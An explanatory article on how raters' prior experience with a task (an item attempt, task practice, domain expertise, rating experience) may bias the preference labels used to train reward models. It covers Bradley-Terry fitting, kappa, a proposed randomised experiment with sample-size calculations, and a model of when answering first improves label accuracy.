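# How raters' own experience of a task affects the preference labels used to train reward models

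## How preference labels become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to a language model's outputs, such as answers, summaries or code. Developers train it on preference labels, each of which records which of two outputs for the same prompt a person judged better. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who give the labels, called raters, may do the task for a living, may have tried it before, or may first encounter it while labeling. Any effect of this experience on their labels matters because the labels are the reward model's main source of information about what people prefer.

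### Collecting a comparison

An item consists of one prompt and the outputs to compare. Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 2* of his online course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One output attributes the color to Rayleigh scattering, in which air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other attributes it to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater marks the first as better, and that mark is the label. Many real items are harder to judge. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated preference probabilities for four datasets of such comparisons and found that in three of them most pairs had no clear winner.

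The best-documented example of the whole procedure is still InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them by a screening test. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a single rater's standard can enter the data many times from one prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the raters had to infer what the customer wanted. The procedure did not require them to try the task before they judged the answers.

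Other interfaces differ in how much they record. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a choice of A or B before training, which discards most of this detail. Meta kept the strength of preference for Llama 2, using a loss term that required a wider gap in score when the rater's preference was strong. It dropped the term for Llama 3 because the improvement had diminished.

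### From labels to scores

The usual reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number, r. To connect that number with the labels, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any gap in score into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a large positive gap gives nearly 100%, and a large negative gap gives nearly 0%. Adding five points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because only the gap matters. Ouyang's team therefore had to set the zero point separately, so that answers written by their contractors scored zero on average.

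Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product, so developers take its logarithm to get a sum, and flip the sign to get a quantity to minimise. For one label in favour of A the result is:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Suppose the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 69% of the time. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the rater picks A, and −log 0.31, or about 1.17, if the rater picks B. Training on a label shifts the scores to make that label more probable, and the shift is larger when the model had given the label a low probability. Here it is proportional to 0.69 for a B label and 0.31 for an A label.

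Suppose ten raters label the same item, and seven choose A while three choose B. With no gap between the scores, the average loss is 0.69. With a gap of 2 in favor of A, it is 0.73, because each of the three labels for B adds a large loss. The average loss is lowest, about 0.61, at a gap of 0.85, where σ gives A a probability of 70%, matching the share of raters who chose it. This gap is the logarithm of the odds, log(7/3), so the size of the majority becomes a measure of how much better A is. A real reward model cannot set each gap freely, since the same parameters score every item, but training on these ten labels moves the gap towards 0.85.

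### What the formula assumes about raters

That last step holds only if raters disagree because of random error in perceiving a single, shared scale of quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows this assumption by deriving Bradley–Terry from a more general model. On each occasion, the rater perceives the true gap in quality between A and B plus a random error, and picks A if the sum is above zero. If the error follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one) with its scale set to one, the probability of picking A is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) likewise describes the model as treating all annotators as identical and equally noisy.

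Liu and colleagues describe a looser reading, in which the label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. They think much of the field assumes this without noticing. Individuals can then differ to any degree, provided that the raters are a fair sample of the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn. This condition is also hard to meet, since a pool of crowdworkers is not a random sample of nurses or programmers.

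Experience of the task could invalidate either version. Suppose a prompt asks for a function to compute the median of a list of numbers. Output A has tidy comments and a friendly explanation but gives the wrong answer when the list has an even number of entries. Output B is terse and correct. A rater who has just written such a function, or who writes them every week, may check the even-length case first, while a rater who has not may judge by the explanation. Experience could also make a rater less accurate, by leaving them attached to one method so that a sound alternative looks wrong. In both cases the difference between the groups is systematic, so collecting more labels from the same people does not shrink it, and the formula has no term for it.

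The seven-to-three split shows why the labels alone may not reveal the problem. It could come from ten similar raters who each pick A 70% of the time, or from seven who would always pick A and three, all programmers, who would always pick B. The fitted gap is 0.85 in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues, that when raters have different preferences and give only pairwise choices, no finite amount of data can recover the hidden types of rater, and that doing so takes rankings of three or more outputs. A developer who records which raters are programmers can compare the two groups directly, because those types are no longer hidden.

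Pooling raters' labels can also produce patterns that no set of scores could fit. Suppose one rater consistently ranks three outputs A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Scores cannot match all three preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C.

Researchers have loosened the assumption, but often in ways that don't help much here. Some models give each rater a reliability multiplier γ, making the probability of picking A σ(γ(r(A) − r(B))). With a gap of 0.8, a rater whose γ is 2 picks A 83% of the time and one whose γ is 0.5 picks it 60% of the time, so both still favour A. The multiplier describes how sharply a rater perceives the shared scale and can't represent a rater who has a different one. Three programmers who keep contradicting seven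 other raters would therefore tend to be classed as unreliable. Liu and colleagues propose a model of carelessness, in which a rater either judges an item properly or flips a coin. It has the same limit, because carelessness can move the rate at which a rater picks A towards 50% but never past it. If careful raters pick A 90% of the time and a rater is careful on 80% of items, that rater picks A 82% of the time.

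*PEBS* (2026) examines differences between raters rather than noise. Its raters used a 0–100 scale differently, so one person's 70 may be another's 85. A reward model fitted to their pooled scores matched an average rater who corresponded to no actual individual. A forced choice between two outputs, instead of a separate score for each, removes differences in how raters use the scale but not disagreements about which output is better.

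### Agreement, kappa and label accuracy

Developers usually check labels by having several raters judge the same items and measuring how often two raters give the same label. Ouyang's screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported 72% agreement for an earlier summarisation project, ranging from about 65% for the hardest comparisons and least proficient raters to about 85%. Rates in the low seventies are roughly what would result if every item split a large population 84 to 16 and each rater were drawn from it at random.

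Raters who guess will still agree half the time, and more than half if they share a habit such as favouring whichever output comes first. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each picked the first output at their usual rate, regardless of the item. If two raters agree on 70 of 100 items and each picks the first output half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If each instead picks the first output 70% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa falls to (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29.

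| Out of 100 items | Each picks the first output half the time | Each picks the first output 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick the first output | 35 | 55 |
| Both pick the second output | 35 | 15 |
| The raters differ | 30 | 30 |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 58% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.29 |

By the same arithmetic, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if the raters had no leaning towards either position.

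Label accuracy is the share of labels that match an independent standard, such as a test that runs the code. Unlike agreement and kappa, it measures whether the labels are right. For example, three raters might see ten items like the median function, with the correct output placed first in five of them. If all three prefer the tidy, faulty output every time, their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but their label accuracy is zero. If a fourth rater checks the even-length case and picks the correct output on all ten, only three of the six pairs of raters agree, so average agreement drops to 50%. A manager who looked only at agreement would conclude that the one accurate rater was the worst of the four.

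Taking the majority label of several raters reduces the errors they make independently, but not the errors they share. In the summarisation project, using the majority label of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater had independently had the same 72% chance of matching the researchers on every item, the majority would have matched them about 81% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from errors the raters shared. It may also come simply from some items being harder than others, or from inconsistency in the researchers' own labels. These figures are not enough to separate the three explanations.

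Liu and colleagues stress that a preference label typically has no true answer, because people may legitimately want different things from, say, a poem. A reward model's reported accuracy is then only how often it predicts raters' choices. Ouyang's team divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. The small drop is reassuring about new raters of the same sort, but because all five groups came from one screened team, it gives no estimate of how well the models would predict people with a different history with the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) makes the broader point that success with the raters who supplied the training labels shows that a model has fitted their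 judgments, not that those judgments capture what matters.

### Who supplies the labels

In 2025 and 2026, preference labels come from professional raters, ordinary users and AI models. According to Lambert's chapter, professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, usually through data companies. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with buyer and vendor agreeing on instructions at the start and the buyer throwing out much of the first batches. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) names Turing and Mercor among the companies that have entered this market alongside Scale AI. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and let them choose, and Arena, a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes, collects similar comparisons. Teams new to the work often rely entirely on AI labels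 to avoid the cost of hiring people. Outsiders do not know how much of the data behind the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI.

They know little about the rest of the process either. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets are those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that the instructions buyer and vendor agree on normally never leave the laboratory. Technical reports used to include some of this detail, but they have become less dependable. Stanford University (2025) pointed out that Meta published no report for Llama 4 and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late.

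Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on twelve indicators of how openly each describes acquiring its training data, which includes preference labels. The average was 31% for the flagship models of mid-2025. IBM scored 100%, Google 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI 0%. Three of the twelve indicators deal with new data made by people. Their published definitions cover the main sources, the instructions, and the workers' pay, location and protections. They do not cover expertise, so a company could score 100% without disclosing whether its raters had ever done the tasks they judged.

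## Four kinds of experience, and the experiment that would separate them

Even if a company disclosed that its raters were experienced, "experienced" could mean several things. Of four raters judging the median function, one may have just tried to write it. Another writes similar functions every week but has not tried this one. A third studied computer science years ago and remembers how a median works, but no longer codes. A fourth has never programmed but has compared thousands of pairs of chatbot answers. There is no reason to expect all four to give the same labels.

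### Definitions and hard cases

An item attempt is a rater's effort, successful or not, to do the task in a particular item before judging its outputs. Task practice means regularly doing tasks of the same kind, though not necessarily that one. Domain expertise is trained knowledge of the subject, which a person can acquire without practising the task. Rating experience is practice at judging outputs, which a person can have without knowing the subject or ever doing such tasks.

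A literary critic who has never written fiction has domain expertise but no task practice when she compares two openings for a short story. She has some rating experience because she judges prose for a living, although picking the better of two drafts under a company's instructions is a narrower exercise than writing a review. If the prompt asked for a book review instead, she would have plenty of task practice, so a rater's job title alone doesn't show whether she has practiced the task.

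A programmer who tried a problem, failed, and now grades two solutions to it has made an item attempt. She may know exactly where the difficulty lies, but the attempt may also have given her a mistaken idea of what the function should do, leading her to mark down the correct output.

A rater who has made 10,000 comparisons but doesn't know the subject has only rating experience. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) recruited people roughly like this. It collected preferences from 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each of whom had completed more than 10,000 jobs with an approval rate above 97%. Those jobs may not have been comparisons, so the threshold mostly selects people who know the site and satisfy its customers. The term "expert" can be just as imprecise. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot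 Arena* (2023) classes 58 labellers as expert-level because most were graduate students, who may know one subject well but nothing about the subject of the prompt.

Researchers have measured two kinds of experience separately in sport. The review *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* describes a study by Pizzera and colleagues in which 35 gymnastics judges watched videos of vaults. The researchers grouped the judges by licence level, a rough measure of rating experience, and by whether they had performed vaults themselves. Judges with higher licences looked more often at the gymnast's head and arms, and judged better. Judges who had vaulted looked more at the legs, a difference that a single score for experience would have hidden.

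### The person who wrote the prompt

Writing the prompt and needing the answer is different from all four kinds of experience. The person who wrote the prompt knows what the answer is for. If her median function will only ever receive lists with an odd number of entries, the fault in the tidy output is harmless to her, but an outsider couldn't know that from programming skill alone. She may also have no experience at all, since people often ask for code because they can't write it.

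In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had six outsiders label each post. Kappa between the outsiders' majority label and the author's own ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Outsiders probably miss less on most prompts, because an emotion is more private than a reason for wanting a function.

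In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with language models as the outsiders. They asked 26 models to predict users' own feedback on a Chinese AI assistant. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the satisfied users but only 61.5% of the dissatisfied ones. When they told five of the models to infer what sort of user was asking before judging, accuracy rose by an average of 4.54 percentage points. The figures may not apply to human raters, but the gain suggests that the models had difficulty partly because they didn't know the user.

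On public voting sites, people vote on responses to their own prompts. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) had two experts relabel a sample of votes. On one pair of models, the experts agreed with the voters 72.8% and 77.8% of the time and with each other 89.8% of the time. On another pair, one expert agreed with the voters more often (83.1%) than with the other expert (79.4%). The researchers attributed most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes and missing factual errors. Some of it could equally come from voters knowing what they wanted from their prompts.

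An experiment on raters' experience can reduce this problem by giving every rater the same statement of purpose. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters compared coding answers for a user who was described to them. Their instructions were to judge which answer served that user better and to ignore correctness.

### Why expert and crowd pools cannot isolate an attempt

Suppose programmers pick the correct output 65% of the time and crowdworkers 60%. Few of the programmers will have attempted those items themselves, so having done so can hardly explain the five-point gap. The gap could come from their knowledge or practice. It could also come from higher pay, more time per item, a stricter screening test or longer training, all of which often accompany expert work.

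Raters' instructions can differ as well. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required raters of code to check that outputs had enough comments and followed established coding styles, in addition to the standard guidelines. If those raters favour the well-commented median function, their instructions may explain it better than their background. The researchers also kept only the three labels per item that agreed most closely, which could remove a lone programmer's objection.

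Matching the groups removes some rival explanations. *Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists' Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* compared figure-skating judges with skaters who had the same experience performing the double axel, and found no significant difference in accuracy. But researchers can match only on what they have measured. *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making* reports that expert gymnastics judges scored more accurately than less experienced ones. The two groups also differed in age, and the researchers declined to treat the result as direct evidence that experience improved accuracy.

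Comparing raters within one pool has the same problem. Raters who choose to try an item before rating it are probably more careful, or more interested in the subject, than those who don't.

The date of labelling also matters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Among voters who could be tracked for at least a month, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. At that rate, this share would differ by about 11 points between two sets of labels collected six months apart, even if the same people supplied both. Practice at voting can't be the whole cause, because people who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, so a plain choice between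 two outputs is probably less sensitive to timing.

### The experiment

Random assignment would remove all of these differences except those left by chance. Researchers would recruit practising programmers and novices, then split each group at random into three arms. Every arm would label the same items in the same weeks, with the same instructions, pay and total time. The novices need to know enough to get started, so people halfway through a first programming course would be more suitable than people who have never seen code.

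| Arm | Before the outputs appear | With the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 5 minutes writing an answer | 2 minutes |
| Study | 5 minutes restating the prompt and marking its requirements, without answering | 2 minutes |
| Ordinary labelling | Nothing | 7 minutes |

The five-minute figure is only an example and would depend on the task. Two minutes is close to the median of 1.92 minutes per comparison in *JudgmentBench* (2026).

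The difference between the attempt arm and the study arm measures the effect of producing an answer, because raters in both spend the same time with the prompt and the same time with the outputs. Without the study arm, a researcher couldn't tell whether the attempt mattered or whether any five minutes of thought about the prompt would have had the same effect. The ordinary arm shows how raters would judge the outputs if they spent the extra time on them instead. Research on AI decision aids has also separated thought from delay. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes designs in which some participants make a provisional decision before seeing an AI recommendation, while others simply wait 30 seconds for it.

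Raters in the study arm may solve the problem in their heads anyway. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) suggests that some of its students may have begun to do this before rating the answers, especially on the first question, where students spent an average of 60 seconds on a self-assessment. If a fifth of the study arm did so, and a silent attempt had the full effect, a true shift of five points would be measured as four. Marking requirements should keep most raters occupied, and researchers can ask afterwards who worked out an answer.

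A few rules protect the comparison. Raters should never judge their own answers, a precaution researchers took with the trained writers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They should not use a language model for the attempt, since that would amount to reading a third output. They should get no feedback on the attempt, because learning the right answer is a separate treatment. The analysis has to include everyone in the attempt arm, even those who failed or gave up. Dropping them would leave a more capable group than the study arm and undo the random assignment.

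The experiment can show how attempting the task affects preference labels among programmers and among novices, and whether the effect is larger in one group. It wouldn't make any overall gap between the groups easier to explain, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be programmers. To separate practice from expertise, they would also need people who know the subject but don't practise it. They could randomly assign rating experience by having some novices complete several hundred unrelated comparisons first.

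The main outcome is which of the two outputs the rater chooses. About half the items should have an independent test of which output is correct, so that researchers can calculate label accuracy. For the rest, such as pairs of correct functions that differ in style, researchers can only measure whether attempting the task changes the choice. Raters should say separately whether both outputs are bad, because attempting the task could make them harsher on both without changing which one they prefer.

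The experiment should repeat some items in a later session. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters repeated their earlier choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating items, rewording them and changing the order of presentation to identify labels that reflect no settled preference. Attempting the task might give a previously indifferent rater a real preference, which would make repeat labels steadier even if the average choice did not change. Steadier labels are not necessarily better, though, because a rater can consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

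Researchers should also keep each rater's attempt and record how long it took and whether it succeeded. They could then check whether raters favour the output that most resembles their own attempt.

### How many labels and raters

Suppose raters in the study arm choose the correct output 60% of the time, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 65% in the attempt arm. The usual approximation for the number of labels in each arm is:

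n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the five-point shift if it exists. The terms in the second bracket measure how much individual labels vary, and the denominator is the square of the shift. Detecting a shift half as large would therefore take about four times as many labels.

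This calculation treats every label as independent, but labels from the same rater tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.05, individual raters' rates of picking the correct output have a standard deviation of about 11 points around the 60% average. With 50 labels per rater, the required number of labels grows by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45, so each arm needs about 5,100 labels from about 100 raters.

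| Labels per rater | Labels per arm | Raters per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,130 | 213 |
| 50 | 5,070 | 101 |
| 200 | 16,100 | 80 |

Asking each rater for more labels soon stops helping. Even with unlimited labels per person, an arm would need about 74 raters (1,470 × 0.05), because the differences between people would remain. Researchers can remove each rater in turn afterwards to check whether the result depends on one person. In *JudgmentBench*, raters chose the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, and the rate stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% whichever rater was removed.

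Inconsistent raters also make a real shift look smaller. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is consistent with each label having an independent 20% chance of differing from the rater's settled preference (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Errors at that rate shrink a shift in settled preferences to 60% of its size, so an observed shift of five points would mean a true shift of just over eight.

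The full design has three groups of programmers and three of novices. With 101 raters per group, each labeling 50 items, it needs about 600 people and 30,000 labels. Detecting a five-point difference between an attempt's effect on programmers and its effect on novices would take about 800 people in the attempt and study arms alone. At seven minutes an item, each rater would work for nearly six hours, and 600 raters would work for about 3,500. At an assumed average of $50 an hour, their pay would come to $175,000, well below the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small data contract.

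A version with fewer raters would have each rater attempt half the items and study the other half, in random order. Each rater's general leaning would then cancel out, and about 56 raters could be enough for one two-way comparison if attempts affected everyone equally. But raters who have just solved several problems may keep solving them when told only to study the prompt.

### The closest existing tests

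No published study appears to have run this experiment, or randomly assigned raters of language-model outputs to attempt an item before labelling it. The closest randomised test is a laboratory experiment on product ideas from Berg's *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (2016), which Lee (2016) describes. Berg randomly assigned some participants to generate new product ideas and others to describe criteria for evaluating such ideas. Everyone then ranked four product ideas by how well they expected consumers to like them, and Berg compared the rankings with the results of earlier consumer tests. The participants who had generated ideas were significantly more likely to rank the best one first.

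The result suggests that briefly producing something can improve later judgments of other people's work. It does not show the effect of an item attempt, because the participants had generated product ideas in general and had not attempted the four they ranked. The best idea was also highly novel, so generating ideas may have increased people's taste for novelty without making them better judges overall. Because the comparison group had listed criteria, the gap could mean that generating ideas helped or that listing criteria hurt.

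Berg's field study of 339 circus professionals fits the same pattern but doesn't establish the cause. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* reports that performers predicted audiences' reactions to other people's acts better than managers did, and that managers did no better than laypeople. Lee adds that most of the managers had once been performers, so past practice didn't seem to give them an advantage, although performers who become managers may differ from those who don't.

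In the talk *Clear Your Mind by Brainstorming* (Stanford eCorner, 2017), the psychologist Adam Grant recommended brainstorming for five minutes before judging ideas. He advised choosing an unrelated topic, because people who brainstorm about the subject they are about to judge may fall in love with their own ideas. He gave no data for that warning, but it suggests a useful fourth arm in which raters write an answer to an unrelated prompt. If their labels shifted as much as those in the attempt arm, the cause would be producing an answer rather than learning about the item.

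Raab and Araújo (2019), in *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations*, describe an experiment in which Casile and Giese taught blindfolded participants an unusual way of walking. The participants became better at recognising that walk in displays of moving dots, though they had never watched it during training, and those who had learned it best also recognised it best. Judging code may work quite differently, but the blindfold let the researchers separate doing a task from seeing examples of it.

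Studies of AI advice are closer in subject matter but less similar in design. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), every participant answered each question alone before seeing advice from GPT-4o, so there was no comparison group that saw the advice without first attempting the question. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compares clinicians who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing an AI's reading of an image with clinicians who saw the reading immediately. Those who recorded a diagnosis first revised few of their diagnoses, and when they disagreed with the AI, they sought second opinions less often than the other group. However, the clinicians were deciding whether to change their own answer, while a rater chooses between two answers written by someone else.

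*Bias in the Loop* (2025) gives an idea of how small an effect might be. Annotators checked information that an AI had extracted from tables of emissions data. They were right 68% of the time when they had to correct each error they found, and 66% when they did not. This was not an item attempt, because they saw the AI's suggestion before making the correction. If an item attempt also raised label accuracy from 66% to 68%, each arm would need about 8,700 labels, before adjusting for multiple labels from the same rater. That is roughly six times as many as for the five-point shift.

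## When the rater's own answer helps to spot the better output

Attempting an item before reading the outputs should improve a rater's labels, because it gives her an answer to compare with the two outputs and lets her form a view before a fluent output can persuade her. It may also show her which step is difficult. These benefits depend on how the attempt goes, and a failed attempt can make her labels worse than if she had never tried.

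### The argument and the objections

The median of the list 1, 2, 4, 10 is 3, halfway between the two middle numbers. The terse function returns 3, but the tidy, faulty one returns 4 because it takes the upper middle number. A rater who has already worked out the correct median only has to run both functions and compare their results with hers. But if she made the same mistake as the faulty function, its result will match her own. Even a correct answer can be hard to use when the outputs are harder to compare than numbers. For example, two essays on contract law may reach the same conclusion by routes that look nothing like hers.

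A rater who has written a median function may have paused over what to do with two middle numbers, and will then know which line of each output to read first. However, an attempt only reveals the difficulties a rater notices. A programmer who tests her function on 1, 2, 3 gets the right result and may conclude that the task is easy. Raters can also often find the hard step faster by looking for where the two outputs disagree. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) lists several cases in which checking an answer is easier than producing one, such as checking its units, a boundary condition or one step of a supplied proof. In such cases, a five-minute attempt may add little to a one-minute check.

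A rater who reads a fluent, confident explanation first may come to see the problem in its terms and never consider the case it leaves out. If she works out an answer beforehand, the explanation can't have influenced it. But explanations are sometimes persuasive because they are right, and a rater who has settled on a wrong answer may mistake a sound argument for a flawed one, especially if she has become attached to her answer. Her answer may also be less independent of the language model's than it seems, since both could have learned the same wrong rule from similar textbooks.

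### When an attempt pays off

A simple calculation shows how these effects balance. An item has one right output and one wrong one. The rater's own answer is right with probability a, and she then picks the right output. When her answer is wrong, it matches the wrong output with probability m, and she picks that one. Otherwise her answer matches neither output. This would happen if she had confused the median with the mean and got 4.25. She then sets her answer aside and judges as she would have done without an attempt, with accuracy b. Adding up the ways she can be right gives:

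label accuracy = a + (1 − a)(1 − m)b.

Without the attempt, her label accuracy would have been b. The difference between the two is:

change = a(1 − b) − (1 − a)mb.

The first term is the gain on items that she solves but would otherwise have mislabelled. The second is the loss on items that she would have labelled correctly if her own wrong answer had not misled her. The gain is larger than the loss when:

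a > mb / (1 − (1 − m)b).

With b = 0.65 and m = 0.6, the threshold is 0.39 / 0.74, or about 0.53. A rater who solves 80% of the items reaches a label accuracy of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.65, or about 0.85. A rater who solves 30% reaches 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.65, or about 0.48, which is lower than if she had judged unaided and slightly below chance.

| Accuracy without an attempt (b) | Threshold for a if m = 0.2 | Threshold for a if m = 0.6 | Threshold for a if m = 1 |
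|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Raters with a higher b, the accuracy of their judgments without an attempt, have less to gain from attempting the item and more to lose, so they need a higher chance of solving it for the attempt to help. Any chance of solving it is enough if wrong answers never match the wrong output, but if they always match it, the rater has to be better at solving than at judging.

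A majority vote widens the gap between good and bad attempts. If three raters make independent errors, their majority label is right about 94% of the time when each rater is 85% accurate, and 72% when each is 65% accurate. When each is 48% accurate, the majority is right 47% of the time, which is slightly worse than a single rater's label.

The formula overstates the benefit of attempting an item in two ways. It assumes that a rater with the right answer always picks the right output. If she still picks the wrong one 10% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 0.53 to 0.61. It also assumes that her unaided judgment is equally good on the items she can solve and those she can't. But a programmer who can write the median function can probably also spot a bad one without writing her own first. If a rater solves 80% of items and, without an attempt, would label 90% of those and half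 of the rest correctly, her unaided accuracy is 82%. Attempting every item raises it only to 84%, because she would already have labelled most of the solvable items correctly. The 20-point gain in the earlier example is therefore close to a best case.

A rater who knows she is stuck and gives up is less likely to be misled than one who is confidently wrong, because she has no answer that could match the wrong output. She judges the outputs unaided instead. Asking raters how sure they are of their own answers could help for the same reason, provided that more confident raters are right more often.

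### Shared misconceptions

The matching rate m depends on where the wrong output came from as well as on the rater. If a question has four possible answers and raters' errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, m is one third, and the threshold with b = 0.65 drops to 0.38. On a yes-or-no question, m is always 1 because there is only one wrong answer. In free text, m could be close to zero because unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same text.

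Errors are usually related, though. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but people who get it wrong nearly always say ten. If the wrong output also gives ten cents, almost every rater who fails the puzzle will have an answer that supports it. Language models learn largely from human writing, so they are likely to make some common human mistakes.

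Chen and colleagues reach a similar result for AI judges (language models that grade outputs). In their formal model, the judge works out its own answer, then gives a candidate answer a score of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that a right candidate outscores a wrong one, counting ties as half, is ½(1 + c − ρ), where c is how often the judge's own answer is right and ρ is how often it matches the wrong candidate. In the notation used above, c = a and ρ = (1 − a)m, which gives the label accuracy of a rater who has only her own answer to go on (b = 0.5). She beats a coin toss only if she is right more often than she matches the wrong output. With k possible answers and evenly spread errors, she must solve more than 1/k of the items. A shared misconception raises this minimum, so a judge that answers better than chance may still grade no better than a coin toss.

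Developers can estimate a, b and m on a sample of items with known answers. They get a from raters' attempts at the items, m from comparing the failed attempts with the wrong outputs, and b from similar raters who label the same items without attempting them. All three will vary by task, so asking raters to answer first might help on routine programming questions but do harm on trick questions.

This calculation only works for tasks with a right answer. If the prompt asks for a poem about autumn, a rater's own poem is neither right nor wrong, so *a* has no meaning. Comparing the outputs with her poem would measure only how closely they resemble it. Writing the poem might still teach her something, for example that the requested rhyme scheme is difficult, but the formula can't show whether that makes her label better. Many prompts involve both correctness and quality. Two median functions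 may both be correct and differ in clarity, in which case the calculation doesn't apply. If both are wrong, a rater who knows the answer can tell, but a forced choice gives her no way to record it.

### Experts who answered first

The best evidence on how often experts' own answers are right comes from the checking of GPQA (Rein and colleagues, 2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts. Two other experts in the same field tried to answer each question without the writer's solution, and commented afterwards. In a post hosted by NYU, one of GPQA's creators explains what the results show about the quality of the questions.

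The experts gave the author's answer 65% of the time on the full, unfiltered set of questions. The other 35% of responses could be due to faulty questions or experts' mistakes. The researchers read all the responses and found that the expert admitted or described making a mistake in 25% of these disagreements. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74% (0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35). The rest remain ambiguous because the expert may have been right or may not have seen the error.

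In the calculation above, the 65% is a rough estimate of a for specialists on very hard items. If m were 0.6, an attempt would help these experts as long as their unaided label accuracy was below about 0.76. Nobody measured that accuracy, because the experts answered questions rather than choosing between outputs. Their attempts were also fairly short. The post's approximate budget is 15 minutes for each expert check and 30 minutes for writing the question. Fifteen minutes is still three times as long as the attempt in the experiment proposed earlier.

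The concessions suggest that people don't always stick to their wrong answers. If a quarter of the raters whose answer matched the wrong output changed their minds on seeing the right one, the threshold in the main example would fall from 0.53 to about 0.41. The true effect could be smaller, because GPQA's experts were responding to a solution they knew was the author's, whereas a rater sees two outputs with nothing to indicate which is correct.

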